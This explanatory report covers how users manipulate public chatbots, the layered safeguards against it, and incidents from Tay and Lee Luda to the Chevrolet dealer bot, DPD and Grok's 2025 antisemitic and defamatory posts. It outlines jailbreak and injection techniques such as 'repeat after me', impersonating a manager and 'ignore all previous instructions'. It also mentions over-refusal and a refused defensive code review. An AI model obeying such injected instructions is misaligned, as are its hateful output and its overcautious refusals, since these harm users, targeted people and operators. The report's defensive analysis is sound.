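# How users manipulate public chatbots, and how regulated deployments differ

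## What counts as manipulating a chatbot, and how deployments differ

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Manipulating a chatbot means choosing input to make it produce something its owner did not want, from a silly insult to working instructions for a weapon.

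Often one company, the developer, trains a chatbot's model, and another, the operator, offers the chatbot to users and decides what it is for. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a shop with a help assistant on its website is usually only an operator and pays to use another company's model. When the developer and operator are separate companies, each controls only some of the safeguards (all the measures against harmful output, from training the model to closing accounts).

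### One request, seven layers

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot to write an email that imitates a bank and collects the reader's password. In a well-defended product, the request has to get past several of the layers described here, though not every product has all of them.

An operator that requires sign-up can shut out people it has already banned and link each user's requests over time. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for companies that build on Claude models, recommends both sign-up and user IDs. Neither measure stops a new user with no history of misuse. A banned user can also return under another name. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it may ban a person's other accounts and try to block new ones.

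The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message. It might tell the model that it is a bank's assistant and should discuss only accounts. That keeps an honest user on topic and may well lead the model to refuse the phishing request. It is weak against a determined user because, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out, instructions and data do not reach the model through separate channels. The model receives both the operator's rules and the user's message as text. An operator can set a firmer limit outside the model by restricting users to a limited set of prompts, as Anthropic's help page suggests, so that they have no way to ask for a phishing email.

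The input filter is a classifier, a separate model that scores each message for harm and blocks those above a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a model on its own, the same model behind an input gate, and a tiered arrangement that blocks high-scoring messages, passes low-scoring ones, and checks the model's answers to those in between. The model on its own gave 774 answers that the study did not class as refusals. Of these, 481 were to prompts with a harm score of 0.90 or more, so a gate at that level would have blocked them before the model ran. Another 214 were to prompts that scored below 0.30. A gate strict enough to catch those would very likely also block harmless questions, a fault that researchers call over-refusal. Filters can also miss disguised requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes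 attacks that put a request into code or turn its text into a picture, which improves its chances of getting past an outside filter.

The next defence is the model itself. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so a bluntly worded request for a phishing email would probably fail. The operator can also intervene. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier suspects that a user is after spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt in the middle of the conversation, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has conceded its safety features are more reliable in short conversations than in long ones.

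An output filter checks what the model has written. In the Jev study, this check received only the answer, without the user's prompt, so a cover story in the prompt could not affect it. But the check also lacked context, and a polite email from a bank looks much the same whether a bank or a thief requested it. Some output filters work while the model is still writing. Simon Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", quotes Anthropic's description of classifiers that score the text at each step and can stop it partway. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) criticizes two tools, NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard, for treating input and output checks as independent components. When the checks are independent, a suspicious input does not help the output check detect an attack.

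If the email gets past all these safeguards, it can't be taken back from the user, but logs and human review can help stop the next attempt. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps customer data from Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks. Reviewers can also use logs to find patterns that no single message shows. A user who asks for one fake bank email may be preparing a course in fraud prevention, but that is unlikely to explain five hundred such emails from one account.

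Human reviewers judge users' intent, which automated systems cannot do. At OpenAI, reviewers can dismiss a flag, close an account or pass a case on, and the user can appeal. According to CADE, a threat against another person may lead to a call to the police, while OpenAI does not automatically refer users who express suicidal thoughts.

Developers do not claim that any one of these layers stops every attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection, and Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 says that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any company at present. "The attack worked" can therefore mean different things. A researcher who tests a model on its own will count an answer as a success even if the finished product would have blocked it or closed the account an hour later. The finished product may also have weaknesses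 that the model alone does not, because operators add their own documents and tools.

### Trolling, jailbreaks, injections and plain failures

Trolling means provoking a chatbot into offensive or absurd output for amusement, attention or disruption. A user who gets a supermarket's recipe bot to swear allegiance to a pineapple and posts the screenshot is trolling, even though no safeguard has failed, because nobody thought to forbid that output.

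A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent, even if the output does no harm. For example, a user of a children's storytelling app that blocks swearing might ask for a scene with a bad-tempered pirate, and the model writes a pirate who says "damn".

In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that the model treats as an instruction although the operator did not authorise it. In an example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a user of a translation program enters, in place of the sentence to translate, an order to ignore the program's directions and print a taunt. The taunt is harmless, but the user is now giving orders in the operator's place. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from a software-security organisation, also includes users who trigger a direct injection by accident. In an indirect injection,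 the text arrives in other material, such as a web page that the chatbot reads, and the user may be the victim.

A chatbot can also cause harm when no one is manipulating it. For example, a user might ask for a joke for a colleague's leaving card and get one about the colleague's weight. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a much more serious example of inadvertent harm, in which a system fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. Such failures call for different tests from jailbreaks. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure a model's safety on plainly worded harmful prompts separately from its resistance to jailbreaks, and find that a model can do well on the plain prompts and still be jailbroken.

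The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of manipulation. Trolling describes the user's motive, jailbreaking describes which safeguard was bypassed, and injection describes the method. A prankster who overrides a system prompt to get a forbidden slur has done all three.

Specialists disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but Willison objects to this. In his definitions, reprinted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. He complained in 2024 that NIST had got this distinction wrong. NIST's 2025 edition uses a wider category, "direct prompting attack", for any such attack typed by the main user, and it includes both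 jailbreaks and direct injections. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* draws what is probably the most useful distinction, that jailbreaking is a goal and injection is one method of reaching it. Mia and colleagues use a similar rule, counting an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy.

It can be just as hard to tell a jailbreak from a plain request. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whose account Willison quotes, had read the report. Researchers had given Fable 5 deliberately flawed code and asked for a security review, which it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and they used several manual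 steps to turn the result into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considered this useful defensive work, not a bypass.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading and showed Moussouris the report, though she said the company was not paying her. The government's letter gave no details, so its side is hard to assess. Whether a safeguard failed depends on what it was meant to prevent. Jailbreakers do reword requests after a refusal, but if repairing code was a permitted use all along, refusing the first request looks more like the mistake.

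Anthropic also defended itself by calling the reported method narrow, as opposed to a universal jailbreak, which a person can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain. That definition can't be tested without a number for "most". Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it works, exceeds 75% in at least one domain. An earlier Anthropic challenge, which Willison describes, required detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. He thought that bar was too high, since a method that got answers to only some of them would still have exposed a worrying gap. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it states the threshold used.

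### Open platforms and regulated deployments

An open platform is a chatbot that almost anyone can use for almost any purpose, with little or no identity check. A regulated deployment serves a defined purpose under the rules of a sector such as medicine or finance, and is subject to approval, supervision or professional duties. The table shows the typical pattern, with customer-service bots in the middle.

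| | Open platform | Customer-service bot | Regulated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Almost anyone | Visitors to a company's site, or its customers | Patients, clients or staff of the service |
| Identification of the user | Little or none; often just an email address | Partial; firmer after a login | Usually tied to a patient or client record |
| Breadth of purpose | Almost anything | One company's products and orders | One defined task |
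| Who sees the output | The user, and sometimes the public | The user, and staff who take over a chat | The user, and often a responsible professional |
| Monitoring | Automated and large-scale, with human review of flagged chats | Whatever the operator sets up | The operator's own, often with outside supervision |
| Legal duty | General law | General law and the company's duties to customers | Sector rules on top of general law |

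Each row is a scale, and a chatbot can sit at different points on different rows. Its position can also change during a conversation. An airline's bot, for example, may answer anybody's questions about baggage but require a login before it discusses a booking, which changes its place on the identification row. Visibility can vary within a single company too. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes a public "Explore" feed that ranks content partly by its number of likes and lets users keep their own content out of it. A troll can reach an audience directly through such a feed, but would have to share a screenshot to reach one from a private chat.

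Some rows affect manipulation more directly than others. A narrow purpose leaves users less to ask for, at least where the operator enforces it outside the model, and users whose names are on the record have more to lose. The label "regulated" is least informative in the monitoring row. The developers of the large open platforms have teams for this work, and Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Anthropic's help page for other operators lists extra filters and human review only as things to consider. A small clinic's chatbot could satisfy its sector's rules and still have weaker filters than a free public one.

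The clinic knows who is typing, but the developer may see only the requests, because Anthropic lets operators decide whether to send user IDs and asks them to scramble any they do send.

The deployments in every column may use the same model. The public uses Claude directly, and Anthropic has announced that the consultancy TCS will build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. NIST warns that weaknesses in a shared model can carry over into the many applications built on it. So any extra protection in a regulated service has to come mostly from the layers around the model or from the service's narrower group of users.

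### Open access is not open weights

"Open" also has a second meaning, which often causes confusion. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download and run. ChatGPT is an open platform, but OpenAI runs the model behind it on machines it controls, with every layer in place. A hospital could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers for its own patients, behind a login and a filter, and that deployment would be regulated and fairly closed.

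When a private person runs a downloaded model at home, there is no operator to require an account, filter inputs and outputs, keep a log or provide a human reviewer. The user also writes the system prompt. The only remaining safeguard is the refusal behaviour that the developer trained into the model, and the user can remove that too. NIST describes how people with control of a model's parameters do this through further training.

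In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing models while they run and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. They are ready only where the operator cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. Ansari concludes that further training removes controls inside a model, but that controls on an outside platform can survive it. When someone runs a model on a home computer, there is no such platform, and the user is also the operator, so they don't need to manipulate anyone else's chatbot.

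## Recorded incidents, from Tay to Grok

Most of what the public knows about manipulated chatbots comes from a handful of incidents in which a company's chatbot wrote something offensive or absurd and the result spread online. Some happened almost entirely because of what users did, but in others the operator had built or instructed the chatbot in a way that made trouble likely, and pranksters only triggered it.

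### Tay

Microsoft put its experimental chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay had the manner of a young American woman, and Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Anyone with a Twitter account could write to Tay, and it answered in public, so strangers could see and share every reply.

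Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting racist and sexist messages within hours of its launch. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that users had found Tay would repeat text that they tweeted at it with the command "repeat after me". This took no skill, and because users wrote the text themselves, only a check on outgoing posts could have blocked it.

Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" in a statement to eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack, and he accepted full responsibility. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted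 about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

The usual account, that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist, is only partly established. Tay repeated some messages on command, which involves no learning. eWeek says that Tay went on to produce offensive messages of its own. Its model may have changed as it took in users' tweets, it may have followed the tone of the conversation, or the phrases may have been in its original training data. In his apology, Lee described an attack and an oversight but did not say whether or how the model changed. The claim that the users coordinated relies on Microsoft's account.

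### Lee Luda

The next large case was Lee Luda, a chatbot that the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab trained on messages couples had sent each other on the KakaoTalk app. The company gave it the character of a 20-year-old female student and released it on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. Within three weeks it had more than 750,000 users, over 80% of them teenagers (Lee, 2021, *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*).

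Some users drew Luda into sexually explicit conversations and then described online how they had "trained" it to talk that way. Luda also said it hated lesbians when asked about them, and it called disabled people "wrong". DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes the bot as effectively hijacked by its users. That description fits the sexual conversations better than the hateful remarks. Asking a chatbot for its opinion of lesbians is a plain question, so unless earlier messages had set up the hateful answer, it more likely came from the private messages in the training data.

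Scatter Lab at first defended Luda, saying that it had a filter for certain keywords and needed time for additional education. But a keyword filter does little against contempt expressed in ordinary words, and learning more from the same users might not have helped. On 11 January 2021, 19 days after the launch, the company announced that it would suspend the service. According to Vice, it apologised for the remarks and for communicating poorly about its use of customers' data.

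It is unclear whether one person's conversations with Luda changed the replies that anyone else got, so "training" may have meant only steering a single chat. Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, held Scatter Lab responsible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. He also questioned making the character a 20-year-old woman, since women of that age are frequent targets of sexual harassment. Users could exploit the character as much as any weakness in the software.

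### BlenderBot 3

Meta expected abuse when it released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. Adults in the United States could try the chatbot on a website if they first agreed not to provoke it into offensive statements, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). The chatbot could search the internet and had a long-term memory. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to keep improving it with data from public use.

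*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days the bot had repeated stereotypes about Jews and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta kept it online. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, called the replies painful but said that public demonstrations were needed to build robust systems. Users probably didn't teach the bot to make that first weekend's remarks, because Meta's procedure was to collect feedback, retrain the model and release it again.

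Pineau also reported that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. This may understate the share of inappropriate replies, because a user who has just succeeded in provoking a chatbot has little reason to flag the result.

Later data from the same public trial show that users' complaints missed most of the bot's inappropriate replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from August to November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the bot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 60,000 conversations met it. Paid reviewers, three per reply, judged a sample of the bot's replies and found 0.59% inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Users flagged replies as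 inappropriate at nearly the same rate in both groups, 0.099% in standard conversations and 0.104% in adversarial ones.

Inappropriate replies were therefore four times as common in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. Applied to all the replies in each group, the reviewers' rates imply about 19,000 inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in standard ones, so more than a third went to people who, by this measure, weren't trying to provoke them.

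### Bots that learn from users who lie

A chatbot that learns from the public has to treat users' messages, or their ratings of its replies, as evidence of what a good reply is. A thumbs-up on an insult therefore teaches it to insult people. Honest mistakes are less dangerous because they vary and partly cancel out as the data grow, but misleading input from trolls tends to push the chatbot in the same direction, so collecting more of it makes the problem worse.

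Discarding every surprising rating doesn't work either, because some are the corrections that the operator released the bot to collect. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tried to separate corrections from trolling by looking at who sent each rating. In their test, simulated users supply short messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A program learns from these labels and is then tested on sorting 1,000 new messages. The messages came from paid workers, and the researchers simulated trolls by falsifying labels according to fixed rules.

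Each training set had only about 200 messages, roughly ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The ordinary troll reversed 80% of the labels. The table gives the program's error rate after learning from each mixture. For the last column, the researchers used their knowledge of who the trolls were to remove the trolls' data, which shows the best result a filter could achieve.

| Users mixed with helpers | What they send | How they label it | No filter | User-and-message filter | Perfect filter |
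|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | Ordinary messages | Correctly | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Troll | Ordinary messages | Mostly reversed | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master troll | Messages that are hard to judge | Mostly reversed | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary messages | Often at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard messages | Always "safe" | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard messages | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 10% | 5% |
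| Gaslight troll | Only unsafe messages that are hard to spot | Always "safe" | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter in the fifth column first divides the data into portions. For each portion, it trains a model on the others and uses that model to predict the labels. When a prediction and a user's label disagree, either could be wrong, so one disagreement is weak evidence against the user, but disagreement on eight labels out of ten is stronger evidence. The filter discards everything from users whose share of disagreements passes a threshold. From the remaining users, it drops only the messages whose labels differ from the model's predictions.

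With ordinary trolls, using both steps together left an error rate of 12%. Judging messages one at a time left 19% when used alone, and removing whole users left 23%, because even a troll who lies 80% of the time supplies some honest labels.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives each message a trust score:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g(the same user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to the user's label for message x, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message counts relative to the user's record. Suppose a label looks fairly plausible by itself, with f = 0.6, but the user's other labels average 0.2. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.4, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would drop the message. This version left an error rate of 15% with ordinary trolls.

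Every filter that looked at the user's record made things worse against gaslight trolls, who send only veiled abuse and always label it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data then contain no correctly labelled examples of such messages. They consider this kind of troll realistic and leave the problem unsolved.

The gain on real feedback was much smaller. Xu and colleagues filtered BlenderBot users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by user, then trained a model on them to tell good replies from bad. Filtering raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, compared with 88.8% using ratings from paid reviewers. Real users probably gave fewer bad ratings than the simulated ones, since the study found that even people who held hostile conversations often rated replies honestly. Paying people to check a sample looks like a better use of money for operators who can afford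 it.

Hostile users' messages did more harm as training data than their ratings did. When the researchers trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate all the human messages, the automatic quality score of its replies fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. The conversations were useful once labelled, however. Xu and colleagues retrained the bot's safety classifier on reviewed examples, and its score on data from the public trial rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the old classifier had been running during the trial, so the failures in the data were ones it had missed.

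Some developers still ask the public for material to train chatbots. In 2025, PolitiFact reports, Elon Musk asked users of X (formerly Twitter) for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train his company's chatbot. A false claim submitted as true is much like a gaslight troll's message.

### Car dealers and a parcel company

In the customer-service cases, users did not have to teach the bot anything. In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, had a sales assistant on its website. The software company Fullpath supplied it using OpenAI's technology. According to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* (2023), Chris White appears to have been the first to notice that it would do more than sell cars, and he posted about it on the social network Mastodon. Other users had it write computer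 code and recommend rival car brands.

Two users then used direct prompt injections to get lower prices from the bot. According to The Decoder, Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the bot what deal to offer, which lowered the price of a used Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added several gifts. The bot could not check who he was. Chris Bakke told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted.

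Bakke's screenshot spread most widely, with more than 20 million views on X, according to Colombia One. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Fullpath first noticed the incident through an automatic alert about unusual traffic and shut the bot down on the dealer's site. Futurism reports that the offer was not binding. Fraser's deal got less attention, although a 7% discount is much closer to what a real customer might expect a dealer to honour.

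The parcel company DPD had a similar embarrassment in Britain in January 2024. A customer who couldn't get any news of a missing parcel from its chatbot started playing with it. He got it to swear at him and write a poem about how useless it was, and he posted the results. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update, and it switched off the AI part of the service. The customer only had to ask, so the incident involved a missing restriction as much as manipulation.

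### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X. Users can call on it during a public argument, and its answer appears in the thread. On 8 July 2025, a user asked it to identify a woman in a screenshot, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Grok named the owner of an X account, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods, and added an insinuation about her surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what looked like the same video online from 2021. The account seemed to have no connection with the woman in the video.

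Users asked what the remark about the surname meant, and Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. Far-right accounts noticed. In one thread a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

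Grok stopped giving text answers in public on Tuesday afternoon, and many of the posts disappeared. The next day Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put the emphasis on the users. On Friday night xAI apologised and gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought obsolete instructions back into use, and that they stayed active for 16 hours. That period would have ended on Tuesday afternoon, which is consistent with when Grok stopped giving text answers.

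xAI said that it had found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that take out one part of a system at a time to see what changes. One line told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post that it was answering, and the third asked for engaging, humanlike replies. Together these made a hateful post a model for the answer. The effect could build up within a thread, because xAI found that the instructions also reinforced any leaning that users had already triggered there.

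The operator was therefore responsible for a large part of what users seemed to have achieved. X had neo-Nazi accounts before 7 July, and they had presumably already tried to get similar output from Grok. Grok also produced some of the output without goading. The request to identify a woman did not call for a remark about her name, and Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes Grok using a neo-Nazi number code unprompted. Users did, however, ask the leading questions that produced the Holocaust replies and the rape stories.

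xAI's account is not the whole story either. On the Sunday before the incident the company had added another instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed that line on Tuesday, yet the apology blamed only the obsolete ones. An accident with old code is easier to admit to than a deliberate change two days earlier. The finding rests on xAI's own tests, and Engadget's first report described a turn towards antisemitism over "the last couple days", which is hard to square with an update less than a day old.

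Outside evidence shows that such instructions affect a chatbot's answers even when nobody is trolling. The New York Times asked Grok questions under successive versions of its instructions. According to The Decoder's summary, by 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on some social issues, so the effect of the instructions was limited.

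Users can also set a chatbot's tone. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from public threads that involved Grok between March and early October 2025. They found that Grok was generally robust against direct abuse, but users got past its safeguards without complex jailbreaks by giving it a character to play or drawing it into their own tone. The data include the July episode, when xAI instructed Grok to mirror users' tone, so those instructions may partly explain the users' success.

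The incident also affected the next version, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" posts and gave that as its name, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). The model picked up the joke from coverage of the incident, without being retrained on the trolls' work, and xAI had to change its instructions again.

### What makes an incident large

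Tay and Grok replied in public, so their replies had an audience without any effort from the user. Strangers could also join in and build on what had worked for others. Grok's image tool later caused a separate scandal over sexualised pictures, also in public. However, a typical Grok reply is not widely read. Migliarini and colleagues counted an average of 39 likes for Grok's replies and 55 for those of human users in the same threads. The rare reply that spreads is one that someone with a following picks out.

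The dealer's bot spoke to one customer at a time, yet Bakke's screenshot drew millions of views. A chatbot that offers a car for a dollar is funny because it carries a real dealer's name, and the same text from an anonymous program would draw little interest. Customers also have a ready complaint to attach to the joke, as the man with the missing parcel did.

Learning from users is less important than accounts of these incidents suggest. It is unclear how much Tay and Luda learned from their users, and the dealer's and DPD's bots misbehaved without such learning. Learning has more effect on how long the damage lasts. An operator can delete a bad reply in a minute, but if the model has learned from the conversation, someone has to find what it wrongly learned and retrain it. The prospect of teaching a bot probably also attracts trolls, because it suggests that their influence will last beyond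 the conversation.

Size here means attention, which is a poor measure of harm. Nobody got a Tahoe for a dollar, but the posts about a named woman on X had far more potential to hurt someone, even if few people had seen them.

### The attempts that nobody reports

Case reports show that a type of manipulation can work, but not how often, because users whose attempts fail have nothing to post. In the Chevrolet case, Gizmodo reports, Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told reporters that the company's logs showed people trying to manipulate the bot for hours. He said that many attempts had failed and that the bot had given away no confidential data. Horwitz had a product to defend and gave no count, but he was almost certainly right that the screenshots showed only some of the attempts.

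Journalists occasionally report failed attempts to manipulate chatbots. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes an unsuccessful attempt to repeat the trick on other car-sales bots. The bots did suggest a Land Rover as an alternative, so they still didn't behave entirely as intended.

BlenderBot 3 is the only case here for which a reliable rate of inappropriate replies can be calculated, because Meta published the conversations. Screenshots alone can't provide such a rate. Xu and colleagues' figures work out to about one inappropriate reply for every three adversarial conversations and one for every fourteen standard ones. These figures are for a 2022 model on one website, so they are weak evidence about current products.

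The record of incidents also omits chatbots that stay out of the news. Microsoft had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and millions of people were using it when Tay failed. According to Santa Clara University, some commentators called it the nicer of the two. XiaoIce shows that a chatbot open to the public doesn't necessarily fail as Tay did, but the comparison can't isolate a cause because the platforms, the users and the limits on public speech all differed.

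Successful attempts can also go unreported, since someone who wants working malware has good reason to keep quiet. People have much more reason to publish when they did it for a laugh. Collections of incidents therefore contain many insults and offers to sell a car for a dollar, but very little of the misuse that developers' strictest safeguards are meant to prevent.

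## Who manipulates chatbots, why and how often: surveys, forums and chat logs

Researchers have studied how common manipulation is and who does it by surveying users, collecting jailbreaks shared on forums, and searching logs of real conversations. Their figures range from under 1% to more than a quarter, largely because the studies count different things.

### A quarter of weekly users

The highest figure comes from a British survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, though people who answer online surveys for money probably use chatbots more than others do. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. After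 the researchers discarded careless and very fast answers, 906 weekly users remained.

Of the 906 people surveyed, 351 said a chatbot had "intentionally refused an answer or a task". Only those 351 were asked the main question, whether they had ever "tried to make your CA output something it intentionally refused to at first" (a CA is a conversational agent, or chatbot). 114 said they had done so once and 117 said frequently, which together is 25.5% of the 906. In places the paper gives the share as 28%, because it calculates the percentage from 834 participants.

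About two-thirds of the people who had met a refusal had therefore tried to get round it, so trying again looks like the normal reaction. The 25.5% also depends partly on how often chatbots refuse, and it would fall if developers made their models less cautious, even if users' intentions stayed the same. The order of the questions left out anyone who avoided refusals by pasting in a ready-made jailbreak at the start.

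The question covers far more than jailbreaks in the usual sense. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what people had wanted or whether they had got it, so a user who rewords a question about cold medicine after an overcautious refusal counts the same as one who wants to make explosives. One participant explained that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The researchers doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead. The questionnaire also offered no option between "once" and "frequently", so the 117 probably include people who had tried two or three times.

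Participants could give several reasons. The most common was exploring what the chatbot could do or where its limits were, chosen by 129 people, followed by fun (121) and getting the information (120). The researchers had added the option about limits after volunteers in a trial run suggested it. Sixty-five people gave two reasons and 38 gave all three, which leaves about 126 with only one (the paper reports 191, but that doesn't fit its other counts). Nearly half of those who had tried chose only fun, exploration or both, and not getting the information.

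Men were twice as likely as women to have tried (32% against 16%). People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots had also tried more often, as had the newest and the longest-standing users. Age made no significant difference. However, when Grosse and Ebert put these characteristics into one regression model, it could not predict who had tried. The gap between men and women may arise because men in the survey more often used chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment, which may lead to more requests that a chatbot turns down.

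If the sample is sound, about 9% of UK adults had tried to manipulate a chatbot by mid-2024. That share has very likely risen since, because it counts everyone who has ever tried.

### The enthusiasts

Surveys with fixed answers capture little of what people are thinking when they attack a chatbot. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who did this often for *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025). The researchers started with the people who posted most about the subject online and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included machine-learning researchers, an artist, a game designer, and someone who kept inventory at a cannabis farm.

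Most of them did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax, but the model wrote a story in which they discussed their feelings in the woods and hugged. He thought that was funnier than a fight. Others said curiosity kept them going for an hour or two longer than they had planned.

Many also gave reasons that were not on the British questionnaire. They worried about what AI systems might do, and one wanted to show the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Some enjoyed the attention. One participant estimated that their post of a rap song rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people. Another hoped to get a job offer. Only two people in the British survey wrote in their own reason, so concern about AI and the hope of an audience probably matter mainly to enthusiasts.

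Inie and colleagues call the activity "LLM red teaming", although most of these people attacked models in their own time and not on a developer's behalf. They also include a lack of malice in the definition. Their sample could hardly have revealed malice, because fraudsters don't usually post their methods under a name that researchers can contact and, as the researchers acknowledge, participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. The study is good evidence of why people who openly attack chatbots do it, but not of how many others attack them for gain.

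The researchers identified 35 techniques from the interviews and sorted them into 12 strategies and five broad categories. Some attackers changed the language of a request, for example by putting it into code or very formal English. Others used rhetoric that might work on a person, such as starting with a small request and asking for a little more each time. Attackers also invented worlds with different rules, or turned the request into a poem, a game or a part for the model to play. The last group of techniques used features of the product itself. For example, a user who presses the button for a new answer often enough may get one that the model would not usually give.

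Participants rarely worked systematically. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and most kept no orderly record of what they had tried. They borrowed heavily from each other. One estimated that the active core was about a dozen people on Twitter, and even the professionals in the sample collected ideas there. Inie and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, in which people with no special knowledge of computing managed to jailbreak models, although those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often.

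Some users manipulate chatbots that they never chose to talk to. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) discusses people who suspect that an account posting political propaganda on social media is a bot. They reply by telling it to drop its instructions and do something harmless, such as provide a cupcake recipe. If the account posts a recipe, everyone who reads the thread can see that it is a bot.

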